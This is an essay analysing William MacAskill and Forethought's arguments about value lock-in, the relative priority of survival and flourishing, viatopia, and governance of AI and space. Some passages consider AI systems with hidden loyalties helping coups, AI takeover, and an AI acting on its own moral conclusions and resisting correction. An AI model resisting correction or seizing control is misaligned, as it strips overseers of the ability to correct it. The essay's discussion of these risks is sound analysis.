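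Copies are excellent protection against accidents. If ten copies each have an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in that year is 10<sup>−20</sup>. But extra copies don't help against a flaw they all share. If someone has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of finding a trick that subverts them all, the system will last about 10,000 years on average, however many copies there are. The original might also fail to understand a situation its makers never imagined, such as a dispute between kinds of minds that did not exist in their time. It might then enforce something they would have hated, though this wouldn't necessarily end the lock-in.

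**Concentrated power.** Competition between countries, companies and ideologies has been a major source of change, and a single world power would face much less competition. A dictator could still reflect or give up power. MacAskill thinks this unlikely, because moral progress often depends on having to answer critics, which a dictator need not do. He also expects dictators to be more sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative than average. Rivalries within the ruling group could end its rule, as they often have in the past, unless it could fill the government and army with loyal machines.

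In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that "forever" is not at issue, because even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may be right that lock-in would not last forever, but a billion years is long enough for the argument. Hanson has a stronger objection to MacAskill's wish for a central power that could pause change and limit competition between values, because such a power could itself become permanent.

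**Very long-lived rulers.** Death has regularly ended the rule of people whom nobody could remove. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but smaller effect, though accidents would still kill people. If the risk of death were 0.1% a year, people would live for about another thousand years on average.

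The copies may be less loyal than they seem. Stalin wanted power for himself, and each copy might want it for itself, so the members of a Politburo of Stalins could plot against one another. A ruler devoted to a doctrine would have more reason to trust his copies, because any of them could carry out the doctrine equally well.

**Designed successors.** Values also change because children don't simply adopt their parents' views. But most future minds will probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose, and people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of him. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because younger scientists replace older ones who die. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies in a free society could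 end it without any central plan, by each designing minds that share today's views.

This requires much more precise control over a mind's values than anyone now has, and that control would have to last as the mind learned. Designers who disagreed with one another would also preserve some variety, and some might deliberately leave new minds free to disagree with them.

People may become able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a doctrine regardless of the evidence, and a party member might do the same to prove loyalty. Some of these changes would be self-perpetuating. Someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and also to want to keep that desire, has no reason to reverse either choice. Social pressure could spread the practice far beyond extremists.

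Fixed beliefs matter for the long run only if the people who hold them keep power. In a competitive world, people who couldn't learn from evidence would make serious mistakes, and rivals might replace them. MacAskill expects this check on fixed beliefs to weaken as society approaches technological maturity, because there will be fewer surprises left and superintelligent advisers will help rulers avoid errors.

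**Settlement of other stars.** A division of power could last without a single ruler if defence is much easier than attack. Forethought suggests that this could be true of star systems, so the first division of them could last indefinitely, apart from sales and gifts. Auctioning star systems would favour the groups that were richest at the time, and letting groups keep whatever they seized ("seizers keepers") would favour the strongest. The division could come soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival.

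Defenders have had such advantages before. Castles and trenches both favoured them until attackers learned to overcome these defences. The advantage would have to last until there were no more weapons to invent, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

An empire of this size might also be impossible to control. A government that sent a question to a colony 10,000 light years away would wait 20,000 years for the answer. If the colony rebelled, strong defences would protect the rebels too. The founders' values would last only if every colony had an AI that kept following them without supervision, so this kind of lock-in largely depends on first solving the problem of faithful copies.

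Fixed ownership also does not determine how resources are used. The owners of a galaxy could keep it for a billion years and change their minds many times about what to do with it. Settlement would permanently decide who makes the choices, which matters a great deal if few people would choose well. But it would decide the quality of the future only in combination with one of the other mechanisms.

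### From ten years in power to a billion

None of these technologies has to be ready when a group first takes power. Forethought imagines the leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in office for 10 years. They use those 10 years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea is powerful because of the lengthening terms. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each term.

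- If every term lasts ten years, they have about a 0.003% chance of lasting a thousand years.
- If each term is twice as long as the one before, 27 terms cover 1.3 billion years, and the chance of lasting through all of them is about 6%.
- If the risk per term also halves each time, they have an 81% chance of never losing power.

Past dictators never got past the first pattern, because better police and propaganda could not stop them ageing. A group can reach the other patterns only if it keeps gaining new means of control before the old ones fail. That could happen if AI compressed a century of inventions into a decade, but it is much less likely if progress stays at its historical pace.

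The process can also start with good values. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with changes, for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligent AI and built those values into institutions that AI enforced, the founders would have influenced the distant future in roughly the direction they wanted, even though they had none of the technology.

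MacAskill thinks people will try to entrench their values once they can, because they always have. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died in it, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass.

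These cases are good evidence of what people intended, but mixed evidence that they succeeded. Mary's religious settlement barely outlived her, while the destruction of the Cathars was permanent. It may generally be easier to destroy a way of life permanently than to impose one. If so, preventing irreversible losses of this kind is a more promising way to improve the quality of the long-term future than trying to make a good institution last forever.

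### How likely this is

In August 2025, MacAskill cited Metaculus forecasts that gave a 77% chance of AI roughly as general as human intelligence by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. For most of the individual mechanisms, he offers only phrases such as "reasonably likely" rather than probabilities. His only overall estimate, also from August 2025, is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to events other than extinction or AI takeover.

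Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If, for example, there were a one-in-three chance that this century completely settled the value of the future, and we otherwise remained as uncertain as we are now, the expected variance would fall by a third. Many smaller changes that each settled part of the outcome could produce the same expected reduction.

The claim about where the fall comes from is less bold than it sounds. Suppose S is 0.8, and a surviving future has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth almost nothing. The variance is then about 0.074, and finding out whether we survive would remove only 0.0016, or 2%. Anyone who thinks surviving futures differ this much in value already thinks that learning whether we survive would settle very little about the future's value. The third is bolder, and MacAskill doesn't derive it from anything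 more exact than the mechanisms themselves.

### Surviving first and improving later

People who put survival first can accept all this and still ask why the present generation should work on quality. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they could do that work better, provided civilisation survives until then.

This argument fails to the extent that quality becomes fixed early. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, fully solving the problem of quality would gain 0.72. Suppose there is a 30% chance that quality becomes fixed this century, and that work on it now achieves nothing in the other 70% of cases, because later people could do it equally well. Solving the problem now would then have an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.216, compared with 0.02 from removing all the risk to survival. The two gains are equal only when the chance of early fixing is about 2.8%.

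However, this calculation is unfair to the people it is meant to answer. They expect later generations to make the future much better, so they shouldn't accept an F of 0.1 in the first place. Suppose that futures fixed this century are worth 0.1 on average, while those that stay open eventually reach 0.8. If the chance of early fixing is 30%, F is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59.

The gain from removing all risk to survival is now 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.118. The gain from perfecting the futures that become fixed early is still 0.216, but that is less than twice as large, down from almost 11 times as large. The table shows how the comparison changes with the chance of early fixing.

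| Chance that this century fixes quality | Gain from solving quality now | Gain from solving survival if open futures reach 0.1 | Gain from solving survival if open futures reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.02 | 0.146 |
| 30% | 0.216 | 0.02 | 0.118 |
| 60% | 0.432 | 0.02 | 0.076 |

For someone who trusts later generations this much, the two problems are equally large when the chance of early lock-in is about 19%. Putting survival first is therefore reasonable for people who are optimistic about later generations and think lock-in this century is unlikely. That priority is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI will soon give a few people or institutions lasting control, a belief also held by many of those most worried about AI takeover.

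Doubt about whether work on quality would help or harm then becomes the better argument for prioritising survival. In the 30% row, if such work has a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of doing equal harm, its expected gain halves from 0.216 to 0.108, slightly below the 0.118 for survival. MacAskill regards doubts about how much such work can achieve as the strongest argument against his view. Doubt about whether it would help or harm is weakest where the right direction is fairly clear, as in keeping a sadist from ruling the world for ever, and strongest where people would have to choose between rival ideals.

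## What giving weight to flourishing would change in practice

People can work on the quality of the future without choosing between rival ideals by improving the conditions in which later generations will choose. MacAskill calls this aim *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever these turn out to be.

### A way station instead of a blueprint

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill explains that "viatopia" means "by way of this place". He thinks a society can recognise a good position without knowing where it will finally want to go, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see the point of a good education.

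This is his answer to the charge that anyone who wants a flourishing future must have a blueprint for it. He agrees that utopian plans have a bad record. Many of the ideal societies writers have described since Plato now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to find our own designs abhorrent.

He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", isn't enough. Superintelligent AI could bring many huge problems at once. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and piecemeal engineering gives them no way to choose.

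To describe viatopia, MacAskill adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's primary goods might include abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. MacAskill adds some conditions for steering well:

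- Many different futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments tend to win public debates over time.
- Collective decisions help people to achieve what they value.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

He calls the list provisional. One proposal that might belong on it is the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people work out what a good future would be before committing to one. Another is a "grand bargain" that divides the universe's resources between value systems.

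The last condition conflicts with the first, because arrangements that nobody can overturn are themselves a kind of lock-in. Their designers would therefore have to get at least the procedures right. The definition also depends on results, so two societies could be equally rich and free with only one on course for a near-best future, and the people living in them might be unable to tell which.

In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai doubts that we know how to meet two of the other conditions. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most people lack the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to improve their values through reflection. AI may make this worse. The objection is serious because a society that had all of MacAskill's primary goods but reflected badly could still move confidently in the wrong direction.

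Still, viatopia wouldn't have to work reliably to be worth pursuing. Suppose surviving futures are worth 0.5 on average if they pass through a viatopia and 0.05 if they don't, and the chance of a viatopia is 10%. F is then 0.095. Raising that chance to 20% would raise F to 0.14, which would add 0.036 to expected value if S is 0.8. Removing every risk to survival while the chance of a viatopia stayed at 10% would add 0.019.

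### Improving the ship

The "Better Futures" essays compare a near-best future to an island that an expedition is trying to reach. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, a reader preferred to think of society as the ship, already drifting through better and worse waters. The crew's main job would then be to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. The reader accepted that near-best futures are a very small target, but pointed out that MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about reaching it. The reader suggested that if both approaches will probably miss the island, we might as well choose the one that brings improvements along the way.

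Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) makes a related argument about justice. It compares possible societies to points in a mountain range, where higher points are more just. We can judge societies similar to our own fairly well, but we know much less about distant ones, and the route to the highest peak may lead downhill. People who pursue the ideal may therefore give up improvements they could be fairly sure of for a peak they can't locate.

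Whether that is a bad exchange depends on how good the nearby improvements are. Suppose the ship is certain to reach nearby waters worth 0.01 if it aims for them, while heading for the island gives a 2% chance of an outcome worth 0.9 and otherwise yields nothing. Heading for the island is better because its expected value is 0.018, and a 2% chance is not small enough to make the choice fanatical. If the nearby waters are worth 0.5, as an easygoing theory might imply, heading for the island is better only if the chance of success is above about 56%. The reader's advice to favor nearby improvements is therefore strongest for people who reject fussy theories, although the reader accepts them.

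MacAskill also concedes much of the point in arguing for viatopia. He wants people to act as though they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and most of his proposals would improve society as it is now. The two approaches differ when an attractive improvement would be permanent. Someone who wanted only better conditions could accept a pleasant constitution that nobody could ever change, whereas someone hoping for viatopia would want later generations to be able to replace it.

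### Whose values set the goal

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small and unrepresentative group had tied the study of existential risk to its own moral beliefs, although the subject concerns everybody. Viatopia partly meets this objection because it doesn't prescribe a final destination, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good reflection, which options to keep open and how much stability is enough.

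This problem is probably worse for work on quality than for work on survival. One reader of MacAskill's short list of projects, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, suggested that the approach returns to ordinary ethics, since it supports peace, democracy and good government. Another disagreed, arguing that people's values differ much more over what they want to achieve than over what they want to avoid.

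The grantmaker Tyler John put the worry more bluntly in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion. On his "cynical and oversimplified" view, changes to humanity's trajectory are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He thought the most neglected opportunities were those that would shift power only in the future, because people who want power today wouldn't compete for them.

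That may be good advice on where effort achieves the most, but it strengthens the democratic objection. Forethought similarly sees an advantage in working on the ownership of other star systems while few people are paying attention, since sensible proposals might meet little resistance. People who have never heard of a proposal can't object to it, so the lack of resistance is not evidence that they agree.

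MacAskill gives reasons for restraint in *How to Make the Future Better*. People usually achieve more by working for things that others also want, and someone who didn't know which values they would end up holding would rather increase the total gains than one group's share. Anyone who thinks they deserve more power should doubt that they would use it as nobly as they expect. He therefore favours public argument, where success is more closely related to being right, and systems that divide power. Following these good principles would mean telling the public about a proposal even when that makes it harder to pass.

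### Keeping decisions open

The first group of proposals aims to stop anyone from settling the future before people have had time to think.

**AI-enabled autocracy.** A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI systems could replace them. MacAskill draws on a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that AI systems might be loyal to a leader rather than to an institution, or might have loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group might also gain sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

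Laws could require AI systems to act legally and refuse to help with coups, and independent testers could check them for hidden loyalties. Armies could buy AI from several companies so that no single supplier could disable or subvert all of it. If these measures worked, anyone plotting a coup would again need the help of people who could refuse. A society that kept power divided could correct its later mistakes.

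Stopping existing autocracies from dominating the world is harder to do safely. MacAskill suggests speeding up AI in democracies and restricting exports to autocracies, but admits some of his proposals could worsen an arms race. He also thinks a democracy with unrivalled power could itself become autocratic once it no longer needs human labour.

**Projects to build superintelligence.** Whoever builds a superintelligent AI must decide whose instructions or which constitution it will follow. The project's governing board would probably have the final say when the constitution was unclear. If the AI soon did nearly all the world's work, that board could become something close to a world government without anyone planning it. MacAskill therefore prefers a project run jointly by several countries, or a national one with power spread widely inside it. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan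 have some bargaining power because they supply essential parts of the chip industry, and allied countries could increase theirs by building chip factories and data centres.

Work on the quality of the future can conflict with work on survival. Putting all AI development into a single project might reduce the danger of a race, but it would also concentrate power. MacAskill thinks that giving weight to flourishing makes such plans less attractive. It also counts against restricting the use of helpful AI systems for fear that they might conspire, because people might then make their most important decisions without good advice.

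**Temporary commitments.** MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

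An expiry date could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since AI might drive centuries' worth of change in 20 years. But these clauses work only if whoever is in power when a law expires lets it lapse. The leaders in Forethought's example of "lock-in escape velocity", who use each term in office to secure a longer one, would ignore the date. Temporary commitments therefore depend on the measures against autocracy.

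**Space.** The Sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and settlement beyond the solar system could decide who owns nearly everything else. MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale expansion, perhaps through an agreement that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new space law could also make claims outside the solar system depend on international consent.

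A reader objected in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that countries have agreed on few space treaties, and that a dominant power could ignore any it disliked. Moorhouse largely agreed. He doesn't expect binding treaties to hold and doesn't think space governance should be the next big cause, but he thinks other policies might help and that expansion into space could come within decades. His case for working on space governance is much weaker than the amount of resources at stake might suggest.

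### The values and rights of AI systems

MacAskill distinguishes three ways to make AI safer. *Control* prevents an AI from doing harm even if it tries, *corrigibility* means the AI lets people correct it, and *value-alignment* means it wants to do good. He thinks people who care about flourishing should give more weight to value-alignment than people who care only about preventing a takeover.

Leaders will probably rely on AI for advice. A president with honest and thoughtful advisers usually makes better decisions than one surrounded by flatterers, and such advice from AI could similarly improve the decisions of leaders everywhere at once.

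The other reason is that if safety measures fail, an AI that cared a little about humanity might take over without violence, leave people a flourishing society on Earth and build something worthwhile elsewhere. Suppose the risk to survival is 20%, half of it comes from AI takeover, and better AI values would raise the average worth of those takeover futures from 0 to 0.1. The gain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If F is 0.1, that is half the gain from removing the whole risk to survival (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02).

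MacAskill would like AI systems to be unsure about morality and to want whatever is best, even if it differs from what they now believe. He argues that a good method of reflection is an easier target than good values, because a slightly faulty method may correct itself, while an AI with slightly faulty values will probably try to preserve them. In 2025 he thought companies were unlikely to build such systems, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. An AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may also resist correction, so this proposal can increase the risk of an AI takeover.

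The rights of digital beings raise a similar difficulty. If nearly all future beings are digital, early laws about owning them could affect most of the lives that will ever exist. Companies profit from owning AI systems and could train them not to ask for rights. MacAskill wants people to discuss digital beings' economic and political rights now, as well as their protection from suffering. An AI that can earn money and own property would have less to gain from a takeover, but he thinks giving AIs too many rights too soon could make people more likely to lose control.

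Better collective reasoning would help with all these questions. AI could check facts, make forecasts and help governments negotiate. An independent agency could rate AI systems by how well they help users form true beliefs, and donors could pay for AI systems to research neglected long-term questions as soon as they are good enough. MacAskill also recommends better voting methods, such as approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Researchers have recommended such methods for decades, but he notes that major institutions have barely adopted them, because changing how people vote changes who has power. This is good evidence that knowing the answer to a question may achieve little by itself.

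A last proposal is to give more attention to disasters that would kill billions of people without causing extinction. A war or pandemic of that size might destroy democracies, and MacAskill suspects the survivors would be less trusting and open-minded. Such disasters are much more likely than extinction, so even a modest lasting effect on the quality of the future could make them a high priority.

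### How much extra effort could achieve

Forethought says that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it is probably because the problem isn't tractable, meaning that extra effort would bring little progress. Part of the difficulty is a lack of public demand, which also makes flourishing neglected. A campaign for flourishing may have to change what people care about, whereas a campaign against a deadly danger may only need to inform them. Some people also have an interest in opposing reforms, such as giving rights to AI systems they own.

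Work on survival also has more technical solutions that one organisation can carry out alone. For example, a foundation can store protective equipment or fund research on lamps that kill airborne germs. Rules for space and digital minds, by contrast, usually need laws, often in several countries.

Some of the problems will also arise late, when far more AI labour will be available to solve them. Early work on them may prove irrelevant or have effects that nobody predicted. Other problems may arise too soon for a new field to develop around them, since AI safety took many years to develop and superintelligence might arrive sooner than that. Forethought says that work in these areas looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

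The main reason MacAskill and Trammell give for optimism is that work on AI takeover and engineered diseases also seemed hopeless about a decade earlier. Researchers then found more promising approaches, and founders created organisations that could employ people and spend money. But the growth of a field doesn't show how much its work has reduced the danger, and fields that never became promising are easy to forget. MacAskill and Trammell propose starting with small present-day versions of future problems, such as ownership of asteroids before ownership of stars.

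### What their numbers imply

Multiplying MacAskill and Trammell's guesses about scale (100 times) and neglect (10 to 100 times) gives flourishing an advantage of 1,000 to 10,000 times. For the next dollar to do equal good in both fields, progress on flourishing would have to be harder by the same factor, but they guess that it is only 10 to 100 times harder. They also argue that problems which seem at all tractable are often within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability. It is therefore puzzling that they put the two problems only in "the same ballpark".

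Their argument about the factor of 100 assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Suppose a doubling solves 10% of an ordinary problem. If a problem is ten times harder, a doubling solves 1%, and solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If a problem is 100 times harder, it takes 100 doublings, or about 10<sup>30</sup> times the original resources. So if survival is an ordinary problem and flourishing is 100 times harder, the upper end of their guess, nobody could ever solve 10% of the problem of flourishing.

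Work on flourishing could still be worth some effort. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, solving 1% of the flourishing problem is worth 0.0072, over a third of the 0.02 gained by removing all risk to survival. At the most pessimistic end of the guessed range, solving that 1% would require a currently tiny field to grow about a thousandfold.

Logarithmic returns may also help explain the "ballpark" conclusion. An extra dollar does more in a neglected field, but this advantage shrinks as funding grows. If both fields have such returns, the best way to divide a large total budget is in proportion to each problem's scale multiplied by its tractability, regardless of how neglected each problem is now. The table uses Forethought's hundredfold estimate of scale.

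| How much harder flourishing is | Value of the next dollar on flourishing, relative to survival | Best eventual ratio of spending, flourishing to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 times | 10 to 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 times | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 10,000 times | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |

On their own guesses, the first two rows apply. "The same ballpark" describes the right-hand column reasonably well but greatly understates the middle one. If flourishing is only 12 times as large a problem as survival, as it was when Forethought's three cases received equal weight, every figure for flourishing falls to about an eighth of the value shown. In the eventual budget, flourishing would then receive between about an eighth of what survival receives and slightly more than survival does.

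MacAskill and Trammell may also reasonably distrust their own figures. Suppose an improvement has a 5% chance of lasting, and attempts to improve the future have a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. The expected value of the work is then 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.01 of what it would be without these doubts. If their estimate of difficulty doesn't already include them, this hundredfold discount removes the whole advantage of scale.

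They argue that a field few people have tried can't have very low expected tractability, because it might turn out to be quite tractable. For example, if there is a 10% chance that flourishing is as tractable as survival, its expected tractability is at least a tenth of survival's. That is a good reason to pay for some research, but the calculation treats failed attempts as achieving nothing, and an attempt to shape laws or values can also make things worse.

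### The debate of March 2025

*Existential Choices Debate Week* ran from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, "on the margin", work to make our extinction less likely does more good than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

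The organiser, Toby Tremlett, defined the terms in *Announcing* (2025). "On the margin" refers to the best use of the next talented person or donor who has no preference between the two. "Our" means all intelligent life that originated on Earth. The second option covers improvements by means other than preventing extinction.

Under these definitions, much AI safety work counts as improving the quality of the future rather than ensuring survival. If AI systems killed everyone and built a lasting civilisation of their own, intelligent life from Earth would have survived. Moorhouse thought extinction in this sense was much less than 1% likely this century. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, doubted that AI would count as life or matter morally, and put the risk at about 90%.

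MacAskill tried to clear up the confusion in Tremlett's symposium by separating four aims: ensuring that intelligent life has a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Cotton-Barratt suggested contrasting the first and last aims with the middle two, which would have matched the usual idea of survival much more closely.

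The comments in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) show why people voted as they did. Several supporters of work on extinction thought that improving the future mattered more but was much less tractable. Others said extinction is one of the few events with clearly lasting effects. Tremlett pointed out that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. He added that a much wider range of moral views supports preventing extinction.

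On the other side, some people doubted that the future would be worth securing. They pointed to how people treat farmed animals and the possibility that they will treat digital minds the same way. Others thought that concern about extinction would grow by itself but that few people were considering how to reach a worthwhile future once AI is everywhere.

In the symposium, Tyler John defended work on improving the quality of the future with a simple model. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 90% and that the best attainable futures are 1,000 times as good as the future we should expect if we survive. He calculated that preventing extinction would multiply the expected value of the world by 10, while ensuring the best future would multiply it by 100. The second figure should be 1,000, because the 90% risk already lowers the starting expected value and shouldn't be counted twice. The gain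 from ensuring the best future is therefore about 111 times the gain from preventing extinction, rather than about ten times, as John's figures suggested.

Colbourn replied that nobody can reach the best futures without first learning to align a superintelligent AI, and that nobody has shown this to be possible. John answered that alignment may be easy or hopeless, and that extra work on it would achieve little in either case. The same argument could apply to work on flourishing, which is unnecessary if people will come to share the right values anyway and useless if they never could.

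John also admitted that his practice differs from his moral estimates. He said he spends more of his resources on preventing extinction than on improving the future, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

### Do the two aims recommend different work?

One participant in the symposium asked what anyone would do differently after changing their mind. Another found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples, since a wiser and more cautious approach to superintelligence would make both disaster and a poor future less likely. A reader of Tremlett's announcement compared this approach to avoiding a serious car crash, which protects people both from dying and from surviving with terrible injuries. One critic thought the debate was a mistake because it had little practical use and because publicly weighing extinction against other goals could alienate allies.

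The two priorities support some of the same work, but not all of it. The participant who found it hard to think of examples still concluded that work on asteroids, volcanoes and controlling AI looks better if extinction matters more, while work on the rights and experiences of digital minds looks better if quality does. A single superintelligence project is a more important case because it could make survival more likely but the future worse. The Strong World Government example involves the same trade-off. People who design institutions need to consider the debate, while people whose projects serve both aims can mostly ignore it.

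### Pausing AI now or later

MacAskill's proposals include slowing the rapid growth in AI capabilities that might come once AI does most AI research. This would give people more time for nearly every decision described above. Rival countries have a reason to keep going while others stop, but he thinks many leaders would welcome a slowdown. An economy that doubled every six months would be about 1,000 times as large after five years, and people who already hold power may not want to risk so much change. Countries could also watch one another and respond to cheating, which makes cooperation easier than if each had to choose once, in secret.

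He prefers a pause once AI reaches roughly human level. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* found this surprising in someone so pessimistic about the quality of the future. The reader argued that many opportunities to improve the future exist only early in AI's development. A pause now would give people time to study how AI could become good at moral philosophy, and to persuade companies to take the subject seriously, before the first human-level systems begin to give advice.

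The respondent replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI is capable enough to help with these problems, and preferred an international pause in two years to an immediate one. But the respondent accepted that arguing over the date might make any pause less likely, and thought a world about to pause now would be better than the actual one.

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that stopping later would be more difficult. If people could pause only once, the tenfold estimate would still favour waiting unless a later pause were less than a tenth as likely as an immediate one.

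The reader questioned that last condition. A first pause could create the agreements and inspections that a second would need. If an immediate pause is worth 1 on its own, a later one is worth 10, and the first raises the chance of the second by ten percentage points, the total value of the immediate pause is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The first pause could also make a second less likely, because people who saw nothing useful come from it might refuse another. If it lowered the chance by ten percentage points, its total value would be zero.

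Much also depends on whether AI will be good at philosophy and long-term strategy. The reader worried that AI would learn these much more slowly than mathematics and engineering, because people can't check the answers as quickly. Waiting would then bring more powerful technology and more persuasive arguments, but not much more wisdom. The respondent thought AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far, and expected them to speed up philosophy more than the experimental sciences, because philosophy needs only thought.
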